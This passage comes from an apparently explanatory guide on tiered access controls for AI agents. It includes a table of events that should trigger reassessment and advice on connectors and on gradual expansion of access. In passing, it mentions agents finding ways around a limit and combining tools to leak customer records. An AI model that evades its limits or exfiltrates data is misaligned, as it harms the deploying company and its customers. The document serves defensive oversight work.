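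If audited figures showed that one product caused serious losses a tenth as often as another with the same access, and this held across several model versions, a buyer should accept lighter controls for it. But if a few enormous incidents caused most of the total loss, the worst case should still set the tier, even if the rate were low. Until such figures exist, likelihood is more useful for choosing between two products than for deciding how much access to give either.

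### When to reassess

A scheduled review will miss changes that happen the week after it, so the company should also repeat part of the procedure whenever one of these events occurs.

| Trigger | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, including one the product selects automatically | How often the agent makes mistakes, and how well it finds ways around a limit | The tests of every control that lowered the tier |
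| A new default | Who approves actions, and whether the sandbox is on | Steps 3, 4 and 7, starting with a fresh session |
| A new or updated connector | What the agent can reach, and whose content it reads | The whole procedure |
| A new credential, or wider permissions for an old one | The worst single action | The whole procedure |
| A new place to run the agent | Which files, networks and secrets are within reach | The whole procedure |
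| An incident or a failed control test | Whether the recorded answers were ever true | The whole procedure, for every deployment that relies on the same control |

OpenAI points out that an update may let a read-only connector change data, so it recommends blocking new actions until the person responsible for the connector has reviewed them. It also recommends testing tools in combination. One tool that reads customer records and another that sends messages may each seem acceptable, but together they give the agent a way to leak the records.

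The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting with limited access, expanding it gradually, and evaluating continuously to decide when to expand or reduce it. To apply this to the tiers, a company could start the agent in the disposable container and move it to laptops only after the controls there have passed their tests.

After a trigger, the company should treat the affected controls as untested. The laptop deployment would return to Tier 3 when a new version arrived and stay there until the network test passed again. An automated version of the test can run in a few minutes, so the company could run it before installing each release and keep the deployment in Tier 2.
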